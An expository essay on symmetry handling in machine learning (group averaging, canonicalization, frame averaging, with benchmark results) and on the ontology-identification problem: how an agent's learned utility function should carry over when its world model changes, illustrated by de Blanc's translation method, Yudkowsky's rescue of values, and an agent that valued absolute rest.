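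In practice the computer has to search for the maximum, so it tries a finite set of rotations and improves the best one with a few steps of gradient ascent. Lin and Levie tested this on ModelNet40, which contains 12,311 three-dimensional shapes in 40 categories. With a network called DGCNN, their method correctly classified 91.6 percent of randomly rotated test shapes. A version with symmetry built in scored 90.2 percent, learned canonicalization 90.0 and augmentation with extra rotated copies 89.0. They took some of the competing results from earlier papers, so the smaller differences may partly reflect different training.

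### Averaging against canonicalization

In *When and How to Canonize*, Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues (2026) derive an upper bound on the difference between a model's error on its training examples and its error on new ones. The bound depends on how many small balls it takes to cover the quotient for an averaged model, the standard representatives for a canonicalized model, and every description for an ordinary model. If all three networks are equally smooth, the averaged model has the best bound. A canonicalization that preserves the distances between orbits matches it, while a badly discontinuous one may have a bound no better than that of a model with no invariance. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the actual errors follow the same order.

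The experiments do follow it. In one test on ModelNet40, Sverdlov and colleagues assumed that the orientation of each shape was unknown and aligned the shapes by PCA. Each of the three axes could point either way, which left eight possible descriptions. They used Deep Sets to handle the order of the points and compared four ways of handling the signs:

| Treatment of the signs | Accuracy on ModelNet40 |
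|---|---|
| Average over all eight choices | 76.0% |
| Random signs during training | 74.2% |
| Signs chosen by the sum of cubes | 74.2% |
| Ignore the ambiguity | 72.9% |

One experiment used images of handwritten digits in varying orientations and considered the four quarter turns. Averaging over all four scored 97.3 percent. Canonicalization scored 96.5 percent with a learned rule and 95.5 percent with a random one, while an ordinary network scored 94.7 percent. The advantage of averaging is consistent but small, and it requires four runs of the network per image instead of one.

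A better discontinuous rule can recover much of the difference. One way to order the points of a cloud is to sort them by their first coordinate, breaking ties with the others. Another is to follow a Hilbert curve, a winding path through space on which neighbouring positions are always close together. On ModelNet40, an ordinary network scored 44.1 percent with no ordering rule, 69.2 with sorting and 74.2 with the Hilbert curve. Deep Sets, which needs no ordering, scored 75.5. Neither rule can be continuous, but the required number of balls grows exponentially with the number of points for sorting and only polynomially for the Hilbert curve.

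### Exactness and running time

Wang's *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (June 2026) includes networks with symmetry built into their architecture in the comparison. Wang generated motions of points in three dimensions from laws that are exactly symmetric under rotation, trained networks on a limited range of orientations, and tested them on others. The equivariance error in the table is the difference between the results of rotating before and after predicting, relative to the size of the output. The next column divides the prediction error in new orientations by the error in familiar ones.

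| Method | Equivariance error | Error in new orientations ÷ familiar ones | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry built into the network | about 10⁻⁷ | 1.00 | 1 |
| PCA canonicalization, away from ties | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.00 | 1 |
| Average over 60 fixed rotations | 1.2 × 10⁻² | 1.16 | 85 |

With 4 rotations the ratio in the third column was 466, and with 12 it was 96. The 60 rotations are those of an icosahedron, the largest finite rotation group that isn't confined to turns about one axis and flips of that axis. The average is exactly symmetric under those 60 rotations but not under others. Wang calls this method frame averaging, although it uses the same rotations for every input. Averaging over a frame that satisfies F(gx) = gF(x) gives exact symmetry even if the frame has only a few members, so the result doesn't count against frames in general.

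The equivariance error also can't detect the jumps that Dym and colleagues studied, because it compares rotated copies of one arrangement, while a jump occurs between two slightly different arrangements. Near a tie, where the spreads along two axes were almost equal, PCA amplified rounding errors, but the equivariance error was still only 5 × 10⁻⁵. A canonicalized function can therefore have a low equivariance error on both sides of a tie and still jump between them.

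A ratio of 1.00 means that the error is the same in every orientation, but that error can still be large. Another of Wang's tests used 512 training examples and measured error on a scale where predicting no change gives an error of 1. The symmetric network had an error of 0.43 in familiar orientations. A larger ordinary network had an error of 0.22 in familiar orientations but 3.15 across all orientations.

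Wang also broke the symmetry by adding a term to the laws that depended on a fixed axis in space. With 512 examples, the symmetric network's error across all orientations rose from 0.44 to 0.84 as the term grew, because no choice of weights could represent the term. The ordinary network's error fell from 2.25 to 0.94. The symmetric network was still slightly ahead, but the test shows that imposing too large a symmetry group can increase error. All these experiments were small enough to run on a laptop, and the artificial laws used the same kinds of operation as the symmetric networks, which probably made the learning easier.

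### Adding symmetry after training

Averaging can also make an existing network invariant. For a compact group, *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics* (November 2026) restates a guarantee that averaging can't increase the expected squared error if the function we want to learn respects the symmetry and transformed copies of an input are as likely as the original.

Suppose an outcome has two equally likely descriptions, the correct value is 5 for both, and the network predicts 3 and 9. The squared errors are 4 and 16, with a mean of 10. Averaging the predictions gives 6 for both descriptions, with a squared error of 1. The reduction of 9 equals the mean squared distance between the original predictions and their average.

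The paper applied the method to published networks that simulate physical systems. For a fluid containing self-propelled, rod-like particles, averaging over the eight symmetries of a square reduced the error from 0.063 to 0.035 after one step and from 0.94 to 0.59 after ten. Averaging did not help with another kind of flow, because its starting conditions lacked the symmetry of its equations.

The paper also tests alternatives to ordinary averaging, which fails for non-compact groups. One of them, the Weyl unitary trick, handles changes of units by extending the function to complex numbers and averaging over a circle of complex factors, which is compact. If x and y are both lengths, this turns 2x/y + 5x into 2x/y, because only the first term is independent of the unit. The method works for sums of powers like these but may not for networks that use ReLU. In the experiments, neither this trick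 nor frame averaging consistently improved predictions, except on inputs unlike the training data and, for the trick, when data were scarce. Networks trained directly on invariant features did at least as well as an ordinary network projected onto the invariant functions.

### Learned utilities

Much of this carries over to a learned utility function or reward model. If a model scores a room from a list of objects and their positions, Deep Sets guarantees that reordering the list won't change the score. This invariance applies to the inputs of the reward function, whereas methods such as EPIC standardize the function itself. Continuity probably matters more for a utility than for a classifier. A jump that affects few test shapes hardly changes a classifier's average accuracy, but an agent that searches for the highest score may seek out the higher side of the jump.

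The accuracy figures don't transfer as easily to utility functions, because the target was invariant in nearly all these tests. A rotated chair is still a chair, so the experiments measure how efficiently each method learns a function that already passes to the quotient. All the exact methods leave such a function unchanged and differ only on functions that aren't invariant.

For the rod with identical ends and U = cos θ, averaging gives 0 and adaptive canonicalization gives |cos θ|. A weighted frame can assign weight (1 + cos θ)/2 to the description θ and the remaining weight to θ + π. The result is cos²θ, which is highest when the rod lies east–west. Exchanging the two weights gives −cos²θ, which is highest when the rod lies north–south. Both weighted frames are continuous and exactly invariant, so the tests above would not distinguish between them.

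Training an invariant network directly on people's scores doesn't avoid the choice. Suppose people score each description by cos θ, and the labelled end points east in 80 percent of the descriptions of an east–west rod. The invariant function with the smallest squared error gives the east–west position 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the north–south position 0. If the labelled end pointed east in only 20 percent, the east–west position would get −0.6 and the agent would prefer north–south. So the agent's preference would depend on how people happened to label the rod.

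The guarantee about squared error provides a partial check. If the correct values in the earlier example had been 3 and 9, averaging would have raised the mean squared error from 0 to 9. If the test data include supposedly equivalent descriptions equally often, and averaging a reward model over them makes it clearly worse at predicting people's scores, the scores depend on some difference between those descriptions. The designer then has to find out whether people were responding to a real difference in the outcome or to how it was described.

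## When the thing valued turns out to be surplus structure

A utility function that already assigns equal utility to equivalent descriptions needs no repair. The hard case is when an agent learns that its new world model does not include something it values. De Blanc automated the choice of a map from new states to old ones by searching for the map that best preserves the two models' predictions.

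### Translating by prediction

De Blanc's models have finitely many states. At each step the agent takes an action x, and the model moves from its current state to the next with probabilities listed in that action's matrix, Tˣ. The agent then makes an observation, with probabilities that depend on the state just reached and are listed in a matrix A. Subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the old and new models.

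The translation φ gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is the expected value of the old utility under that distribution.

To find φ, de Blanc also needs a return map ψ from the old states to the new ones. (De Blanc writes it as φ⁻¹, although it doesn't have to undo φ exactly.) We can then predict what an action does in the new model by taking a detour: translate the state with φ, apply the action in the old model, and translate the result back with ψ. This detour, ψT₀ˣφ, should match T₁ˣ for every action, and the opposite detour, φT₁ˣψ, should match T₀ˣ. The observations should agree too, so A₀φ should match A₁, and A₁ψ should match A₀. (The printed formula has an extra factor in these last two terms. It seems to be a slip, since it would apply a map between states to a list of observations.)

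De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the true probabilities are p and the predicted ones are q, the divergence is the sum of p·ln(p/q) over the possible results. It is zero when p and q agree, and large when q gives a low probability to a result that often happens. The best φ and ψ minimize the total divergence.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that its corridor has four locations. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to be at the right end. It then discovers that there are five locations. A computer search started from random maps between the old and new locations, improved them in small steps, and found several local optima. The best of ten runs matched each end with the corresponding old end, and each end's neighbour with the corresponding old neighbour. It mapped the middle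 location to the second old location with probability 0.503 and to the third with probability 0.496. The right end therefore has utility 1 and the other locations have utility 0, as one would hope.

The middle location has no real counterpart in the old model. Translating a state to the old model and back returns the end locations to themselves with near certainty, but returns the middle location to itself only 28 percent of the time. This would matter if the agent had a different goal, such as being in the second location from the left. The same φ would then give utility 1 to the second location and about 0.5 to the middle one.

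### Four identical rooms

The corridor's ends look different from the rest of it, which helps the search. Suppose instead that the old model has four identical rooms in a ring, numbered 0 to 3 clockwise. The agent can move one room clockwise or anticlockwise, and it sees the same thing in every room. The agent's utility is 1 in room 0 and 0 elsewhere. The new model has the same structure, but its rooms are labelled a, b, c and d.

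We can match room a with any of the four old rooms and match the others in clockwise order. Each of these four maps reproduces every move and every observation, so its total mismatch is zero. But each one puts the valued room in a different place. De Blanc's search would settle on one of them because of its random starting point, and the agent would then have a definite goal that nothing about the rooms explains. (Four mirror-image maps also score zero, if the return map adds a half turn, but they lead to the same four utilities.)

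Averaging the four utilities gives every room 1/4, since each room is the valued one under exactly one map. A single uniform map, which sends every new room to each old room with probability 1/4, gives the same result. Yet this map scores much worse than the four it averages. A prediction routed through the old model gives each room probability 1/4, whereas each move actually leads to one particular room. Each prediction therefore has a divergence of ln 4, or about 1.39. Two moves, four starting rooms and two directions of translation make 16 predictions, for a total of about 22.2. No return map can do better, because the uniform map discards all information about which room the agent was in.

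De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the models and to be an isomorphism whenever the models are isomorphic. These two requirements conflict in the ring example. Rotating the new ring by one room leaves its structure unchanged, so a map that depends only on structure must treat all four rooms alike, which no isomorphism does. Keeping the first requirement leads to group averaging, and keeping the second leads to an arbitrary gauge fixing.

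The agent's position can break the tie. Suppose it believed it was in room 3 when it changed models, and it now knows it is in room c. If it matches c with 3, then the valued room is d, which is one step clockwise from c, as room 0 was from room 3. De Blanc's criterion can't use this information because it compares only the models, not the agent's beliefs about its current state. If the agent had no idea which room it was in, the average loses nothing, because every plan already had a 1/4 chance of ending in room 0.

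### When a translation must exist

Some newer work asks for an exact translation, which may not exist. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) represents an ontology as a function that maps each possible history to a list of numbers, the strengths of various features. A linear ontology translation is a linear map that recovers the old list from the new one for every history. For example, if the old model records a ship's total mass and the new one records the masses of its hull and cargo, adding the two recovers the old number. But if the old model records the ship's absolute velocity and the new one records only relative velocities, no map, linear or otherwise, can recover the old number, because two histories that differ only in absolute velocity have the same relative velocities.

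Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that another agent's model contains its concepts. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X1 and X2. Each uses a hidden variable to account for all of the correlation between X1 and X2, but their variables may differ. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can guarantee that Bob's variable determines hers if and only if she can also work hers out from X1 alone and from X2 alone. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example, because we could work it out from either of two well-separated parts of the gas, and once we know it, we learn nothing more about one part from the details of the other.

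In one half of the proof, Bob could use X1 itself as the hidden variable, since no correlation is left to explain once X1 is known. Alice's variable must then be a function of X1 and, by the same argument, of X2. Absolute velocity fails this test because no observation determines it. Alice could add it to a perfectly accurate model, but she would have no guarantee that anyone else's model contained it.

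The theorem covers small errors as well as exact cases. It doesn't imply that every concept that fails the test is surplus, because Bob might happen to use the same concept, and something that leaves evidence in only one place can still be real.

### Rescuing the utility function

Even when we can translate a value, we may wonder whether the agent should keep it. Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses this in *Rescuing the utility function*, an article on Arbital, which was an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI alignment. In his example, people who value warmth in the world for its own sake learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could conclude that nothing is really warm and that the universe contains nothing of what they valued, or they could value the motion of the particles, since that is what warmth turned out to be. Yudkowsky recommends the second response as a default,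 so that if X turns out to be made of Y, we feel about Y as we felt about X.

The argument for this is that we had no reason to expect the lowest level of physics to match the concepts we were born with. If only fundamental things could have value, people would value nothing, however the universe had turned out.

Yudkowsky says explicitly that coherence can't settle the matter. Someone who has lost all interest in warmth and has no wish to regain it is consistent, and so is someone who values the motion of particles. A person who is still confused could become either, so an argument for rescuing the value has to appeal to intuitions they already have. This seems right, and it applies to any method of translating utilities. A theorem can show that a translation exists or is unique, but it can't show that an agent would be irrational to drop the value instead.

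Some rescues are less straightforward. If people had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers as well as that of fires, they would have to decide whether both still mattered once they learned that the two had different causes. Or suppose they believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that this fluid made warm things good. When they learned that caloric didn't exist, it would be more sensible to go back to their original feelings about warmth and apply those to the new theory than to look for the most similar thing in physics, which Yudkowsky suggests might be electricity.

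Heat is an easy case because the motions of the particles determine the temperature. In de Blanc's terms, each state in the new model corresponds to a temperature in the old one, so the old utility carries over. Absolute velocity isn't made of anything in the new model, so there is no Y for Yudkowsky's default to apply to. Absolute velocity is closer to caloric, and the question is whether there was an earlier feeling to go back to.

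### Preferences about events

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, suggests that the difficulty comes partly from defining utility on complete physical states of the universe. In the alternative, which Demski takes from the work of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, an agent assigns probabilities and utilities to events, such as "the house will be warm tomorrow". It doesn't have to assume that any complete description of the world exists. If A and B can't both happen, their utilities have to satisfy

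U(A or B) = (P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)) / (P(A) + P(B)).

Suppose a warm house has utility 10, and the agent later distinguishes a house warmed by a fire from one warmed by a radiator. If these are equally likely, their utilities must average 10, so they could be 12 and 8 but not 12 and 12. The agent can learn about particles in the same way, by dividing its old events more finely, so it never has to replace the whole domain of its utility function. This fits how people behave, since students who learn quantum mechanics don't usually change their taste in art.

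In a review below the post, Vanessa Kosoy agrees that changes of ontology are a real problem but thinks this framework offers only a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent describes events and how its utilities change as it makes observations. Kosoy also cites another theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, as evidence that an agent can cope with the problem and still have a utility function, although that theory has its own restrictions.

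They also disagree about utilities that can't be computed from a complete history. Demski's example is an agent that gets 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. A finite stretch of history without a press can't show that the button will never be pressed, but the agent can still act on the probability it assigns to a future press. Kosoy replies that this probability can be uncomputable too, for example if the button is pressed when a randomly chosen program halts. Demski later wrote that the post had combined several separate points into a false dichotomy for illustration. The point about events doesn't depend on the one about computability.

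The framework helps less with surplus structure than with heat. The event "I am at absolute rest" can have a utility, and the formula keeps that utility consistent with the others. But the value of any plan then depends on the probability that the plan leads to absolute rest, and neither the formula nor any observation supplies that probability.

### An agent that wants to be at absolute rest

Suppose an agent controls a spacecraft at rest relative to the Sun. The agent gets a utility of 1 if the spacecraft's absolute speed is below 1 kilometre per second and 0 otherwise, and it slightly prefers to save fuel. It then learns that there is no such thing as absolute velocity.

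The agent could discard the value and keep its other preferences and the trade-offs between them, so it would save fuel. Its remaining preferences would contain no arbitrary standard of rest, but Yudkowsky's argument implies that nothing forced the agent to discard the value rather than look for a substitute.

Discarding the value is hard if the agent is still slightly unsure about the physics. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes a diamond-making agent that can only consider universes made of indivisible classical atoms. When it sees evidence of quantum physics, its best explanation is that a giant computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics, so it tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation. The article points out that an agent would behave the same way if it believed in quarks but gave every universe made of them the same utility. Similarly,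 suppose the spacecraft's agent is 99.9 percent sure that absolute velocity doesn't exist, and gives all speeds the same utility in that case. The remaining 0.1 percent chance that absolute velocity exists can still determine what the agent does, if it cares little enough about fuel. To discard the value completely, the agent has to stop caring about absolute rest even in universes where absolute rest exists.

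The second possibility is to average the utility over boosts. Boosts, like shifts, have no uniform probability distribution, so we have to average over a limited range and let the range grow. For velocities along one line and boosts from −R to R kilometres per second, the spacecraft's speed is below 1 kilometre per second for a fraction 1/R of the boosts once R is large. This fraction shrinks to zero as R grows, whatever the spacecraft does, so the agent ends up indifferent to its speed and makes the same choices as if it had discarded the value.

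With a different utility, averaging doesn't even remove the dependence on the description. Suppose the utility is minus the square of the velocity, the spacecraft's velocity is v in some description, and its engines can change it by a. The average utility is −(v + a)² − R²/3. The last term is the same for every plan, so the agent prefers a = −v, which brings the spacecraft to rest in whichever description the agent started with.

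The agent could instead keep absolute velocity in its model as a quantity that affects nothing else. This is like the "One True Gauge" view of the electromagnetic potential. It preserves the original utility function exactly but makes the agent's choices depend on its prior probabilities. Suppose the agent gives a 60 percent probability to the Sun being at absolute rest, and 40 percent to the frame of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. The Sun moves at about 370 kilometres per second relative to this radiation. The agent will stay at rest relative to the Sun, because that gives it a 60 percent chance of being at absolute rest. If the probabilities were reversed, it would use its fuel to change its velocity by 370 kilometres per second. Both hypotheses predict the same observations, so no evidence can change these probabilities.

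Such an agent is coherent, but that doesn't mean we should expect to find one. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a post from April 2026, separates the claim that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal from the claim that realistic training and competition would leave it with an arbitrary one. An agent that spent its fuel on an undetectable quantity would probably do badly against rivals that didn't.

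Finally, the agent could rebind the value to a physical standard such as the microwave background. Velocity relative to the background is invariant, like the distance x1 − w between a particle and a wall, and the agent can measure it. At 370 kilometres per second, the radiation ahead looks about 0.0034 kelvin warmer than its average of 2.7 kelvin. The agent still prefers one velocity over all others and can check how close it is to that velocity.

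However, the choice of standard is arbitrary. The spacecraft is at rest relative to the Sun but moving fast relative to the background radiation, so the best action depends on which standard is used. The background also lacks some features of absolute space. Because the universe is expanding, two distant spacecraft that are both at rest relative to the radiation around them move apart, whereas two bodies at absolute rest would stay the same distance apart.

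Using the spacecraft itself as the standard of rest would make success trivial, because it is always at rest relative to itself. McFadzean (2025), in *Ontological Refinement and Semantic Transport*, proposes a set of rules, one of which forbids this kind of redefinition. The proposal comes from an independent project with ChatGPT as a named co-author, and is more a list of conditions than a worked-out theory. The rules also exclude basic terms whose meaning the agent simply asserts, which would seem to exclude the bare posit. They do allow a concept to correspond to nothing in the new model if the agent can explain why it used to rely on the concept and why that reasoning fails. The agent can do this for absolute velocity, because Galilean spacetime keeps acceleration without it.

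If several standards seem plausible, Arbital advises against optimising a weighted mixture of them and suggests that the agent ask its programmers which one they meant. For example, suppose the spacecraft's utility is minus the square of its speed relative to the chosen standard, and it gives equal weight to the Sun and the background. Its best speed is then 185 kilometres per second relative to each, so it uses a lot of fuel without coming to rest relative to either.

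### Was the value about the surplus structure?

How much the agent loses depends on what it valued. Suppose it had always described the world with the Sun at rest, and its utility was minus its speed. In those descriptions, its speed was equal to its speed relative to the Sun, so "absolute rest" may have been only a label for rest relative to the Sun. Minus absolute speed and minus speed relative to the Sun differ only in boosted descriptions, where the Sun moves. The agent never used one, so its past choices can't show which of the two was its utility.

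We can ask the agent to imagine, in the terms of its old theory, two universes that are alike except that everything in one moves 370 kilometres per second faster. If it doesn't care which one it is in, absolute velocity was only a label, and rebinding the value to the Sun corrects the notation without changing what the agent wants. If it prefers one of them, its value was about absolute velocity, and no invariant utility function can preserve that preference.

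*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) gives a reason to investigate before acting. It uses the same event-based framework as Demski and considers an agent that can divide an option into more specific versions and work out what each is worth. The paper assumes that the option's current utility equals the expected utility of its versions after this reflection, and that the versions might turn out to differ in utility. The agent then does better on average by reflecting first, because it can choose the better version.

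For example, suppose the agent expects to conclude that one of the two standards of rest is worth 16 and the other 4, with each equally likely to be the better one. "Come to rest" is currently worth 10, but after reflection the agent can choose the standard worth 16. Reflection still helps if the agent has some doubt about whether rest matters at all. If there is also an even chance that both standards are worthless, the current value is 5 and the expected value after reflection is 8. London and Mohseni assume that the burden of reflection is small, and show that if each round carries a fixed burden and brings smaller gains than the last, the agent should eventually stop.

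London and Mohseni open with an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. After talking, they find that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. For both, "the orange" was a label for something more specific. London and Mohseni limit their theory to cases like this, where people specify more precisely what they already care about. It doesn't cover an agent that cared about absolute rest itself, since learning that two situations are the same merges options instead of dividing them.

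Yudkowsky suggests another test, asking what someone would have come to value if they had always known the true theory. A passenger might have wanted the spacecraft to be at absolute rest because moving vehicles made them ill. Acceleration causes the illness and is the same in every boosted description, so the passenger can keep the whole original concern without choosing a standard of rest. A passenger who wanted absolute rest for its own sake can give up the wish or adopt a substitute, such as rest relative to the microwave background, but can't claim to have wanted the substitute all along.
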